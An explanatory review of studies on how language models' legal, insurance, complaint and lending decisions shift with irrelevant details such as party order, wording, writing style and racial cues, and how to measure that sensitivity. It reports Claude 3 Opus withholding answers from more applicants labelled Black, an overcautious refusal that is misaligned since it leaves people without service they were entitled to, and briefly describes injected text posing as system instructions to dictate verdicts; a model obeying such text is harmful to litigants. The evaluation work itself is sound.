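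Some flips come from a consistent preference for one position, and others from random variation. A model that always chose the party listed second would flip on every reversal, while a model that chose at random would flip half the time and choose each position in half its runs. Mistral Small is closer to the first pattern. Its figures imply that in about nine out of ten flips it chose the party listed second both times. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning looks more like the random model. With so few trials, its 58% flip rate is not clearly different from 50%, and it chose the party listed first in 51% of its runs.

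Suttle and Lillis found a significant preference in eight configurations, three for the party listed first and five for the party listed second. Their test treats paired runs as separate, so it probably misses some preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget is not among the eight, but its percentages imply that 18 of its 21 flips favoured the party listed second. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven less than twice in a thousand times.

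A model that consistently favors the party listed second can treat parties unequally. If a court's template always lists the claimant first, that preference works against every claimant, though the court can at least detect it and run each case in both orders. If the model's answers are unstable but favor neither position, the only objection is that they are arbitrary.

The order test has two other limits. Reversing the order swapped the parties' names as well as their arguments, and also swapped the names in the closing question about who should prevail, so the test cannot show which change caused the flips. The test also paired the most persuasive advocate with the least persuasive one. A clear difference in the quality of argument should make the answer more stable, so order might matter more when the advocates are evenly matched.

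The advocate's skill is harder to classify as an irrelevant feature. A fair hearing requires a judge who can be persuaded, but if the judge always sides with the better speaker, the party who can afford that speaker wins. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the model acting as judge. Better legal points may explain some of those wins. But the models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rate them lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their ratings are a weak standard for judging the models.

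A low persuadability score can also be misleading. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least affected by the quality of the advocate. But when it received only an argument against its earlier ruling, it changed sides 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis infer that the smallest models had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones when they received both, which made their choices more random.

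Conversational format had a large effect in the same one-sided experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its ruling in 11% of trials when it was given the facts and the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when it was given the same argument as a reply to its own earlier ruling. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning changed its ruling less often in a conversation (6%) than in a fresh prompt (19%). The law, the facts and the argument were the same in both formats. A lawyer who disputes a model's answer in a chat may therefore get a different result from one who makes the same point in a new chat.

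### Saying what a text ordinarily means

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a contract or statute. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, put that question to language models in two cases. One concerned whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, and the other whether a person threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained". Newsom reasoned that the models can predict how people use words because they are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing.

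Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reworked this and other published experiments. They argue that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can change the output, often enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued in 2024 that models were already good enough to interpret many contracts. Jonathan Choi tested that claim in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Arbel and Hoffman's experiment had used 20 machine-written paraphrases, but Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each of their five scenarios, then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports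 that Choi found considerable sensitivity to wording across models, training methods and ways of reading the output.

Ten thousand paraphrases give precise results for five scenarios, but five scenarios are a small sample of contract disputes. Some paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, and the rewriting included the question and the disputed term. If the issue is what a particular word ordinarily means, replacing it with a near-synonym may change the right answer.

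Purushothama and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing only the form of the question. They used 138 invented insurance claims based on real policies. Earlier researchers had surveyed the public about these claims and collected about 30 answers for each. The plainest form asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". The other eight forms reversed the options to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered choices A and B. The 15 models ranged from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers took each verdict from the probabilities of the first token.

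Some models' answers barely changed with the facts of the claim. With the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 92% of the claims, and three gave the same verdict on all 138. Both versions of the smallest Llama 3 model answered "covered" every time, and the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B always answered "not covered". Most people thought that 84 of the claims were covered and 54 were not, so a model that always answered "covered" would match the public's majority view 61% of the time.

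All nine forms of the question led to the same verdict in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and claim. That figure overstates the problem, because some of the forms are difficult for people too, such as the one asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. A model that tends to say "yes" will also contradict itself whenever the question contains a negative, however clear the claim is. But difficult negatives do not explain all of the inconsistency, because even without the four forms that most often produced the odd verdict out, the other five agreed only 33% of the time.

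The mildest change, switching "yes or no" to "no or yes", had a much smaller effect, altering at most 22% of verdicts, judging by the published counts. GPT-4 was also steadier than the headline figure suggests. It gave the same verdict on all nine forms for only five of its 138 claims, but on at least seven forms for 125 of them.

Litigants have a reason to look for favourable wording. Asking the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B model whether it agreed that a claim was *not* covered, instead of whether it agreed that the claim was covered, changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points. An insurer and a policyholder could each ask a fair-sounding question and bring the court opposite answers, and a judge who asked the model only once could not detect the problem.

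Most of these models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the idea that exposure to vast amounts of writing is enough to make a model an authority on usage. The results count against that idea, but they are much weaker evidence about current reasoning models. The paper describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to prompt changes. Its answers still did not track the public's well, so its stability did not necessarily make it a better guide to ordinary meaning.

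### Applying a statute to facts

As with the pathology slides, a test of how models apply statutes has to change relevant facts as well as irrelevant ones. The defendant's wealth should not affect which offence applies, but evidence of self-defence should.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a test that changes details of Chinese criminal cases and checks which articles of the criminal code a model names. In one half of the test, the changes are legally irrelevant, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the order of the narrative, or a citation to a statute that does not apply. The model should name the same articles as before. The other half makes legally material changes, which should lead the model to name the new correct set of articles. For example, an intentional act becomes a negligent one, the sum involved crosses a threshold, or the defendant surrenders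 to the police, which makes a further article apply. A decision-maker that missed material changes could convict people of the wrong offence, even if its answers were consistent.

The researchers compared GPT-5.2 alone with GPT-5.2 inside LexGuard, a system they designed. In LexGuard, the model reads the case once as prosecutor and once as defence lawyer, each time listing facts and the articles that might apply. A logic program then checks the facts against formal versions of the statutes and discards any article whose conditions they don't meet. The formal rules don't include the defendant's wealth, so wealth can affect the result only by changing what the model extracts from the case. An average case takes about ten calls to the model and costs eight US cents.

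| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Named exactly the right articles after a material change | 69% | 77% |
| Named the same articles after misleading text was added | 6% | 26% |
| Was right both before and after misleading text was added | 0.8% | 16% |
| Lost a right answer when misleading text was added | 56% | 50% |

The first row is the most useful. In cases where the law required a new answer, GPT-5.2 on its own missed the correct set of articles nearly a third of the time, and LexGuard removed about a quarter of those errors. The cases were short, averaging 135 Chinese characters, and some pairs combined several edits. One example adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to a bribery case, so one cannot tell from a wrong answer which of the three facts the model missed.

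The other rows are weak evidence about harmless details, although they come from the half of the test in which answers should stay the same. The text added in those rows was an attack that cited invented authorities, ordered the model to reach a particular verdict, or posed as system instructions. The 6% also comes from a strict measure, because adding or dropping any one article counts as a change, and real cases in the two collections involve four or five articles on average. Chen and colleagues don't report how often answers change when the same input is run again.

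Very few answers were right even before the attack. The last two rows together imply that GPT-5.2 alone had the complete list right in only about 2% of cases beforehand, so the 56% describes a small and unusual group. For LexGuard, the results for individual attacks show that at most 11% of answers were right beforehand, which is inconsistent with 16% being right both before and after, unless the two sets of figures come from different runs. The study is therefore better evidence for how to design a test than for how much LexGuard protects against irrelevant details.

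Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models multiple-choice questions on law and medicine, then deleted the questions and left only the answer choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87% on the legal questions when it could see them and 65% when it could not, compared with 25% for random guessing among four choices. Its medical score without the questions was 52%. Four other changes, which included replacing the letters with Roman numerals and removing the labels, moved Gemini's average legal score by about four points at most. A deployer that tested only reformatted questions would therefore miss that much of the legal score did not depend on the questions.

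The same study gave models European Union legal documents with misleading alterations, such as a changed effective date. Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5% with the genuine documents to 14% with the altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues describe this as excessive deference to authority, and the prompt did allow the model to discount misleading material. But a law's effective date is legally material, and a clerk given the altered document might well make the same mistake. The result shows a weakness in checking sources rather than sensitivity to irrelevant details.

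### Are the cases too hard to be a fair test?

The two studies of disputes deliberately used hard questions. Suttle and Lillis chose split appeals because persuasion matters most where experts disagree, and they expect a competent decision-maker to answer straightforward questions consistently whatever the parties argue. Most legal work is closer to the straightforward kind, such as a late rent payment or an insurance claim that plainly falls within the policy. A model that changes its answer on an appeal that divided senior judges might still answer these routine questions consistently. The way models produce text gives this idea some support, since small disturbances mainly change an answer when the alternatives are almost equally likely.

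However, a case that divides judges need not be close for a model. When given no arguments, the larger configurations gave their usual answer to these appeals in 88% to 97% of runs. In the main experiment, each configuration leaned significantly towards one party in at least six of the 15 cases, and some did so in 13 or 14. Cases that are easy for people may also be difficult for models. In one of the insurance claims, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. GPT-4 gave a high probability that a policy for escapes of water covered the claim, but only 17% of people agreed. Lawyers therefore cannot identify the cases where a model's answers will be unstable just from which cases they find hard themselves.

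None of these studies measured flip rates on a representative sample of routine legal decisions, so the objection may still hold for such cases. But there are many routine cases, so even a low flip rate would matter. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims, of which 50 are seriously contested. If the excess flip rate is 20% for the contested claims and 1% for the rest, an irrelevant change would alter about ten outcomes in each group.

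One could instead accept that the instability is confined to hard cases, and reply that these are where the parties most need equal treatment. In a routine case, the loser can compare the decision with a clear rule and challenge any mismatch. In a contested case, a model can write a plausible opinion for either side, and nobody reading it could tell that the result depended on whose name came first. Even if there is no uniquely correct answer, the losing party can demand one based on the law, the facts and the arguments.

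That reply is persuasive when the model decides the case or an official usually follows its recommendation, but less so when the model only summarises each side's position for a judge. It supports the argument from unequal treatment more than the prediction of failures, because if both outcomes of an appeal are legally defensible, switching between them doesn't make the model's answer wrong. It also doesn't show that a model is worse than the existing system. The judges in these 15 appeals disagreed with one another, and a different panel might have reached the opposite result in some of them.

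## What happens in lending, complaint handling and compliance checks?

Banks, insurers and public agencies apply written rules to files, and researchers have tried language models on several of these tasks. A loan officer uses facts such as income, debt and credit score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. A complaints handler reads a customer's account of what went wrong and decides whether to offer a remedy, such as a corrected record or a refund. A compliance reviewer checks a file against the organisation's policy and notes every requirement the file fails to meet. A money-laundering investigator reviews software alerts about unusual transactions, dismisses the harmless ones and escalates the rest.

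A written rule makes it easier to say which features are irrelevant. Suppose a home insurance policy covers burst pipes unless the house stood empty for more than 60 days. The policy's wording is enough to show that the claimant's spelling is irrelevant, so no panel of doctors or judges has to decide.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health insurance claims. Claims experts and language models broke policies and laws into small true-or-false rules, and the experts set how the rules combine to determine the payment. A model then changed the facts behind one rule at a time and left unrelated evidence alone, so the rules determined which judgments should change. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, changed between 3% and 7% of the rule judgments that should have stayed the same. For broader judgments, such as what caused the loss, the range was 6% to 16%.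 The paper does not report how often judgments change when a model is given the same claim again, so ordinary variation may explain some of these changes.

Qwen3.5-27B was the steadiest of the six models on both measures, but also the least responsive. When the new facts should have changed a broader judgment, it changed its answer only 52% of the time, compared with 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### One complaint in 36 styles

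Complaint handling leaves more to discretion, and customers describe their grievances in very different ways. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether the way customers write affects the remedy they get. The study used real complaints about financial companies from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Three systems chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. Two were OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of a written answer.

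GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, which produced 72,000 rewrites. Each OpenAI model judged only its own rewrites, so a difference between the two models' results could come from the writing or the judging.

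Complaints written in the style of an older, college-educated or higher-status person received slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in how often complaints received money was between education levels. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to college-style complaints 0.47 percentage points more often than to high-school-style ones. Because it awarded money in only 8.6% of cases overall, the high-school style received about 5% fewer payments. Whether the writer sounded urban or rural made no detectable difference.

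Individual decisions varied much more. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev. These rates look low partly because most complaints get no money in any style. Priest's figures imply that when GPT-4o-mini awarded money to one version of a complaint, it would have awarded none to another version about 22% of the time. The implied rate for GPT-5-mini is about 28%.

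The two sets of results measure different faults. Group bias is a consistent tilt for or against people who share some characteristic, while arbitrariness is a change in one person's decision for no good reason, in either direction. If 1,000 complaints were each written in a college and a high-school style, and GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% flip rate applied to these pairs, the decision would flip in 38 of them. With a gap of 0.47 percentage points, about 21 of the flips would favour the college version and 17 the high-school version. An audit that compared only the number of payments for each style would find a difference of four or five and miss the other flips, because they cancel out.

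Some of those flips would happen without any change of style. When the models judged identical texts again, GPT-4o-mini changed the remedy for 2.8% of them and Jev for 2.5%. These baselines cannot be subtracted directly from the 3.8%, because they count every change of remedy, including a switch from no action to a correction, while the 3.8% counts only changes in whether the customer gets money. But GPT-4o-mini's baseline for money changes alone should be no higher than 2.8%, so its flip rate exceeds that baseline by roughly one to four points. The published repeat runs do not cover GPT-5-mini, the model with the highest flip rate.

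Priest could break down the variation in more detail for Jev, using the probability it gave to a monetary remedy. Effects of style that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint. Which model had done the rewriting accounted for 47%, mostly the particular wording for 39%, and the order of the options and chance for 12%. Most of the instability therefore has little to do with the social group a writer seems to belong to, and the same customer might get different answers if they described the same overdraft fee twice.

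A rewrite that altered a fact could justify a different remedy, so two outside models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a material change in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and the two models seldom flagged the same rewrites. Among rewrites that neither model flagged, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 94% of its rate for all rewrites of the same 40 complaints. Altered facts seem to explain little of the instability, although 40 complaints is a small sample.

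The models did respond to facts that should matter. Priest edited 200 complaints to describe either a documented error by the bank or the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions.

Priest also converted every complaint into one plain, polite style before the decision. On the three-step scale of remedies, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. It also reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that complaints in younger and less educated styles did better. It did not detectably make individual decisions more stable, so a bank could correct a group bias this way and still make nearly as many arbitrary decisions.

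The study has no correct remedies to compare the answers with, so we cannot tell which flips were harmful. A language model also generated the styles meant to show how an old or a poor person writes. Real complainants may differ less from one another, or in other ways. The study did not vary race, dialect or whether English was the writer's second language.

### Mortgage applicants and race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found much larger group differences in an experiment on mortgages. The researchers took 1,000 real US loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, with the applicant's race given as Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%. In later experiments they replaced the racial label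 with a first name and surname, or with a city, as the signal of race.

| Signal of race | Approvals, Black compared with white | Interest rate, Black compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating the applicant's race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| A name that most people associate with one race | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| The city with the largest or smallest Black share in the state | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

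An approval gap of 8.5 points means that at least 8.5% of the paired applications got different decisions. The share could be higher if some decisions changed in the opposite direction. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds a denial gap of one to two points among real US lenders after accounting for observable risk, and attributes at least part of that gap to risk factors missing from the data.

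The label mattered most for weak applications. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that extra interest would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. Higher debt relative to income also widened the gap. In medicine and law, too, irrelevant details mostly change the answer in borderline cases, but in lending the changes went in one direction, against Black applicants.

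Lenders would rarely put an applicant's race in a prompt, so the results for names are a better guide to practice. The results for cities are harder to interpret, because a city can affect a property's prospects and also hint at the owner's race.

US fair-lending law forbids lenders to use race even if it predicts repayment, so a lender could not justify the model's use of race as a way of pricing risk. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in late payment between Black and white borrowers in a sample of 1,000 approved loans. Slides with the same title (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) put the difference at 1.1 points with a standard error of 4.2. This is weak evidence that the two groups repay equally, because the sample could have missed a gap of several points.

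The April 2024 experiment tested eight models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and two sizes of Llama 3. All eight recommended higher rates for applicants labelled Black. Approval results varied more between models, partly because the Llama models approved nearly everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of applicants labelled Black, compared with nearly 100% of those labelled white. Its usual explanation was that race should not be a factor in lending, but a bank relying on the model would have left a larger share of Black applicants without an answer.

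Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. Both results come from prompts with an explicit racial label, which is easy to identify as the detail to disregard. They do not show that the added sentence would work when only a name suggests race.

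More recent tests with names have found little or no effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race. The test used only 12 underlying loan applications and could not rule out a small racial penalty in the lending rankings.

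Progress in the models may not be the whole explanation. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, also found no approval gap between 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications with Black and white names, and the models they tested included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. However, race still left a trace in the models' internal calculations, and artificially strengthening that trace could reverse decisions. The choice of cue may also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A lender that tests only the effect of names could therefore miss effects of dialect or neighbourhood.

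### What do banks and payment companies test?

Developers of compliance tools mostly check whether a model finds the right problems and gives consistent results on reruns. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Claude Opus 4.8. The model first turns the bank's lending policy into a list of rules, then checks each corporate loan application against every rule. Voboril ran the first step five times on the same 90 paragraphs. Of the 37 different rules the model produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical.

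For the second step, the prototype checked 11 real applications and found 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy. In one of the two misses, the application lacked covenants (conditions that the borrower must keep to) for the current loan but listed some from an earlier loan near the end, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to. A natural test would be to move or relabel the old list and see whether the verdict changes. Voboril reports no such test and no repeat runs of the second step, which decides whether a file passes.

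*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the payment company Visa, came closer to testing an irrelevant feature, in this case the author's name. Five models explained why some types of merchant are riskier than others, then scored one another's explanations out of ten. Each model scored the same text both with and without the name of the model that wrote it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own work 0.77 points above the other models' average rating, while GPT-5.1 rated its own 0.33 points below. Hiding the names reduced these gaps by about a quarter on average.

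An author's name should not affect the score, so this test does change an irrelevant detail, and it repeats the scoring. But some effects are tiny. GPT-5.1 gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanation 9.02 with the name and 8.90 without it, a difference about as large as the typical spread between repeats. The test also covers automatic graders, so it does not show whether a merchant's name or the wording of its file would change its risk rating.

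Research on money-laundering alerts has mostly tested how models respond to relevant facts. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that must cite evidence for its decision to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. They changed relevant facts, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checked whether the decision and its stated reasons changed accordingly. The system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this measure, using synthetic data. Investigators need to know this, but the score does not show whether the decision would also change if the bank's notes listed the same transactions in another order.

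*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports some of the few flip rates for insurance and customer service. The study gave 11 models invented cases in ten fields and changed the person's identity, the prestige of a source, or whether the text presented the same facts positively or negatively.

| Decision | Identity changed | Prestige changed | Positive or negative wording changed |
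|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan | 0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Approve an insurance claim | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Recommend an investment | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Escalate a customer's case | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

Changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions across the ten fields, and only the investment results clearly exceed that rate. This control measures the effect of small edits, not how often decisions change when the same prompt is repeated. Each figure comes from about 110 pairs, so 5.5% is about six flips. The investment result for prestige may also include reasonable changes of decision. One case attributed a "buy" rating to JP Morgan's top analyst in one version and to an amateur's blog in the other, and a sensible investor might give the analyst's rating more weight.

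The evidence in all these fields is more limited than in medicine. The studies of complaints and mortgages have no reference answers like those the clinicians gave, so they provide flip rates or group gaps but no harmful flip rate. The insurance benchmark has correct answers, but it varies relevant facts. Basu and Chakraborty's ten fields do not include benefits claims or money-laundering alerts, and results from loans or refunds may not apply to them.

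### One model on every file

When a bank has many loan officers, their errors partly offset each other, because one officer may be hard on untidy applications and another may not notice them. If the bank uses one model for every file, the same error recurs in the same direction. If GPT-4o-mini handled 100,000 complaints, half in each education style, with the gap that Priest measured, people who wrote in the high-school style would receive about 235 fewer payments than those who wrote in the other style. A rejected borrower might also meet the same error at a competing bank that used the same model.

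Arbitrary flips also add up, although they favour no group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing names on job applications changed individual scores even where the average gap between groups had vanished. It warns that modest flip rates can produce many arbitrary outcomes in a large organisation, with no record of what caused them. Applicants cannot detect the problem either, because each sees only one version of the file and one decision.

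Using a single model does make errors easier to find and correct. A bank can run thousands of counterfactual pairs through the model in an afternoon, which it could not do with its loan officers. One sentence added to the prompt can then change how the model treats every later applicant. A badly chosen correction, such as Priest's plain style with Jev, would affect every branch just as quickly.

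## How should sensitivity be measured?

Even with thousands of counterfactual pairs, a bank can get a misleading estimate of a model's sensitivity. The estimate depends on which pairs the bank builds, how it grades the answers and what baseline it subtracts.

To measure sensitivity, experts in the task first decide which features are irrelevant. The tester then writes pairs of cases that differ in one such feature and checks that the relevant facts are the same in both. The model answers each version several times, a grader records the substance of every answer, and the tester subtracts the repeat baseline (how often answers to the same version differ). Finally, the tester reports the direction in which the answers changed and how many of the changes could injure someone.

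### Choosing the features and checking the pairs

Experts disagree about relevance, so a test needs several experts and a rule for combining their judgments. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared models' answers to paired questions about palliative care. They decided that 91% of the answers should not differ between the two versions. They agreed much less on whether the answers showed bias. The measured rate of bias was 15% when a majority of graders had to see it, and 57% when one grader was enough.

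Results also depend on the kind of expert consulted. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians found bias in 12.7% of one set of paired answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, and specialists in health equity found it in 18.3%. The equity specialists were also more likely to think that the ideal answers to the two versions of a question should differ. A pair with different ideal answers does not belong in a test of irrelevant features, so the choice of experts also affects which pairs the test should include.

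*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes a rule for handling such disagreement. Two or three intensive-care physicians would review each planned change, and the tester would revise or drop any change with less than 80% agreement. With so few reviewers, this nearly requires unanimity. The pilot study did not apply the rule.

A tester can also have experts answer the cases themselves. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected three physicians' recommendations for each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same across versions. Changes of sex or tone still cut DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy by an average of 14.2 points and GPT-4o's by 3.6. This largely answers the objection that the rewriting gave the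 models a good reason to change their answers. It can't show that doctors are more consistent than models, because the cases were selected for having consistent majority recommendations from doctors.

An edit can change the facts of a case without changing the right answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" and "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and there were none where both thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer. Yet fever is relevant in most consultations. Reviewers therefore need to say whether the two versions describe the same patient, as well as whether the same answer fits both.

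Software can do much of this checking, but simple measures of similarity are unsafe. They may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close because most of the words match. Alkaeed and colleagues tested whether the original and reworded messages each implied the other, a method meant to avoid this problem. Those tests removed 224 of the 2,000 rewordings. Two language models then rejected 23 more, but the clinician reinstated eight of those, so the later review removed only 15. The clinician's review took three weeks, and a hospital testing its own messages would have to allow similar time.

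A mistake in the test pairs can look like sensitivity in the models. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe such a mistake in the first, withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, their test of automatic graders. They had asked graders whether a text was accurate in one wording and whether it contained errors in another, so "yes" meant opposite things and a grader that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. The clue was that every model had nearly the same flip rate, since similar rates across very different models suggest a problem with the questions.

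### How much of the sensitivity comes from the grading?

A grading program can record flips that the model never made. Comparing option letters instead of the content of the options probably inflated the MedGemma flip rate. Other programs score an open answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". For multiple-choice questions, a program may ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to each option. Those probabilities can shift when the template labels the options differently, even if the model would have written the same answer.

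Hua and colleagues found that replacing rigid grading with a model grader cut Gemma-2's standard deviation across prompts from 0.28 to 0.005. Several further checks support their case that rigid grading inflates measured sensitivity. A second model grader gave almost the same spread. Switching to a model grader made little difference on mathematics problems, where the rule-based program already recognised equivalent expressions. The standard deviation also fell sharply for the older Llama 2, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the low figures are not simply due to newer models being steadier.

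Better grading also made the models' rankings more consistent across prompt wordings, although less so on hard questions. A rank correlation of 1 means that two wordings put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on school-level science questions, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The choice of wording could therefore still change which of those four models someone picks for difficult work.

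The human-graded answers are even stronger evidence against treating sensitivity as an artefact. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, with twelve templates per question. The table shows how often the answers to a question were all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates.

| Question set | Model | Identical correctness under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|
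| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six combined | | 73% |

The first row comes from the same model and question set as the standard deviation of 0.005, and the two figures are compatible. Suppose a model's answers to 860 of 1,000 questions stay the same across templates, while each of its other 140 answers is equally likely to be right or wrong. The number of right answers would then vary between templates with a standard deviation of about six, or 0.6 of a percentage point. The average hardly changes because the random variations mostly cancel out, but anyone who asks one of those 140 questions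 has an even chance of getting a wrong answer.

Each question had twelve chances to change, so the 27% of questions with mixed results is not a flip rate. Hua and colleagues also report how well the templates agreed beyond chance, with a score of 0.81 for the combined set. At that score, two templates picked at random would disagree about correctness on at most about 9% of questions. For GPQA, the limit is about 16%. These figures exclude switches from one wrong answer to another. They also don't subtract changes that would occur when repeating the same prompt, although the models ran at settings meant to give the same reply each time. The MATH templates changed the worked examples in the prompt as well as the wording.

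So better grading steadies average scores and many of the rankings, but it lowers the flip rate without removing it.

Automatic graders are language models too, and their verdicts can depend on how the tester words their instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items from human-labelled datasets, running each item twice with each of two wordings of the same instruction. When graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points more than repetition did. The extra drop was 5.7 points when they checked whether a statement was accurate, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages.

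The five-point scale caused much of the coherence result. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A tester can therefore get steadier grades by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply told the patient to see a doctor, and by using exactly the same instruction for both versions of a case. Hua and colleagues' grader was also given the right answer, which should make its task easier than judging whether a statement is true without help.

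A stable grader can still be wrong, so people need to check a sample of the grades, especially the grades for answers that appear to flip.

### Subtracting the right baseline

The repeat baseline depends on the task and the server as well as the model. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how often answers switched between right and wrong when a server handled the same requests in a different order. About 6% switched on a set of mathematics problems, but only about 0.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. When the model's weights were in a more compact number format, the rates were 7.1% in mathematics and 2.6% on MMLU. The format therefore added about 1 percentage point in mathematics and about 2 on MMLU, so the raw rates alone would wrongly suggest that it had a larger effect in mathematics.

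Perturbation tests are needed even when a model's scores are steady across reruns. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three services in which a model calls software tools. Scores varied 11 to 58 times more across reworded prompts than across reruns of the same prompt at fixed settings. Of two model sizes from one provider, the one that was steadier on reruns was less steady under rewording.

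The tester should run both versions of a case several times. Suppose a model advises calling the clinic in 60% of runs on a clean message and 90% of runs on a misspelt copy. Two runs of the clean message disagree 48% of the time, while a clean run and a misspelt run disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting the clean baseline alone would give an excess disagreement of minus six points, even though the typos changed the advice. Two runs of the misspelt message disagree 18% of the time, so the average of the two baselines is 33% and the excess is nine points.

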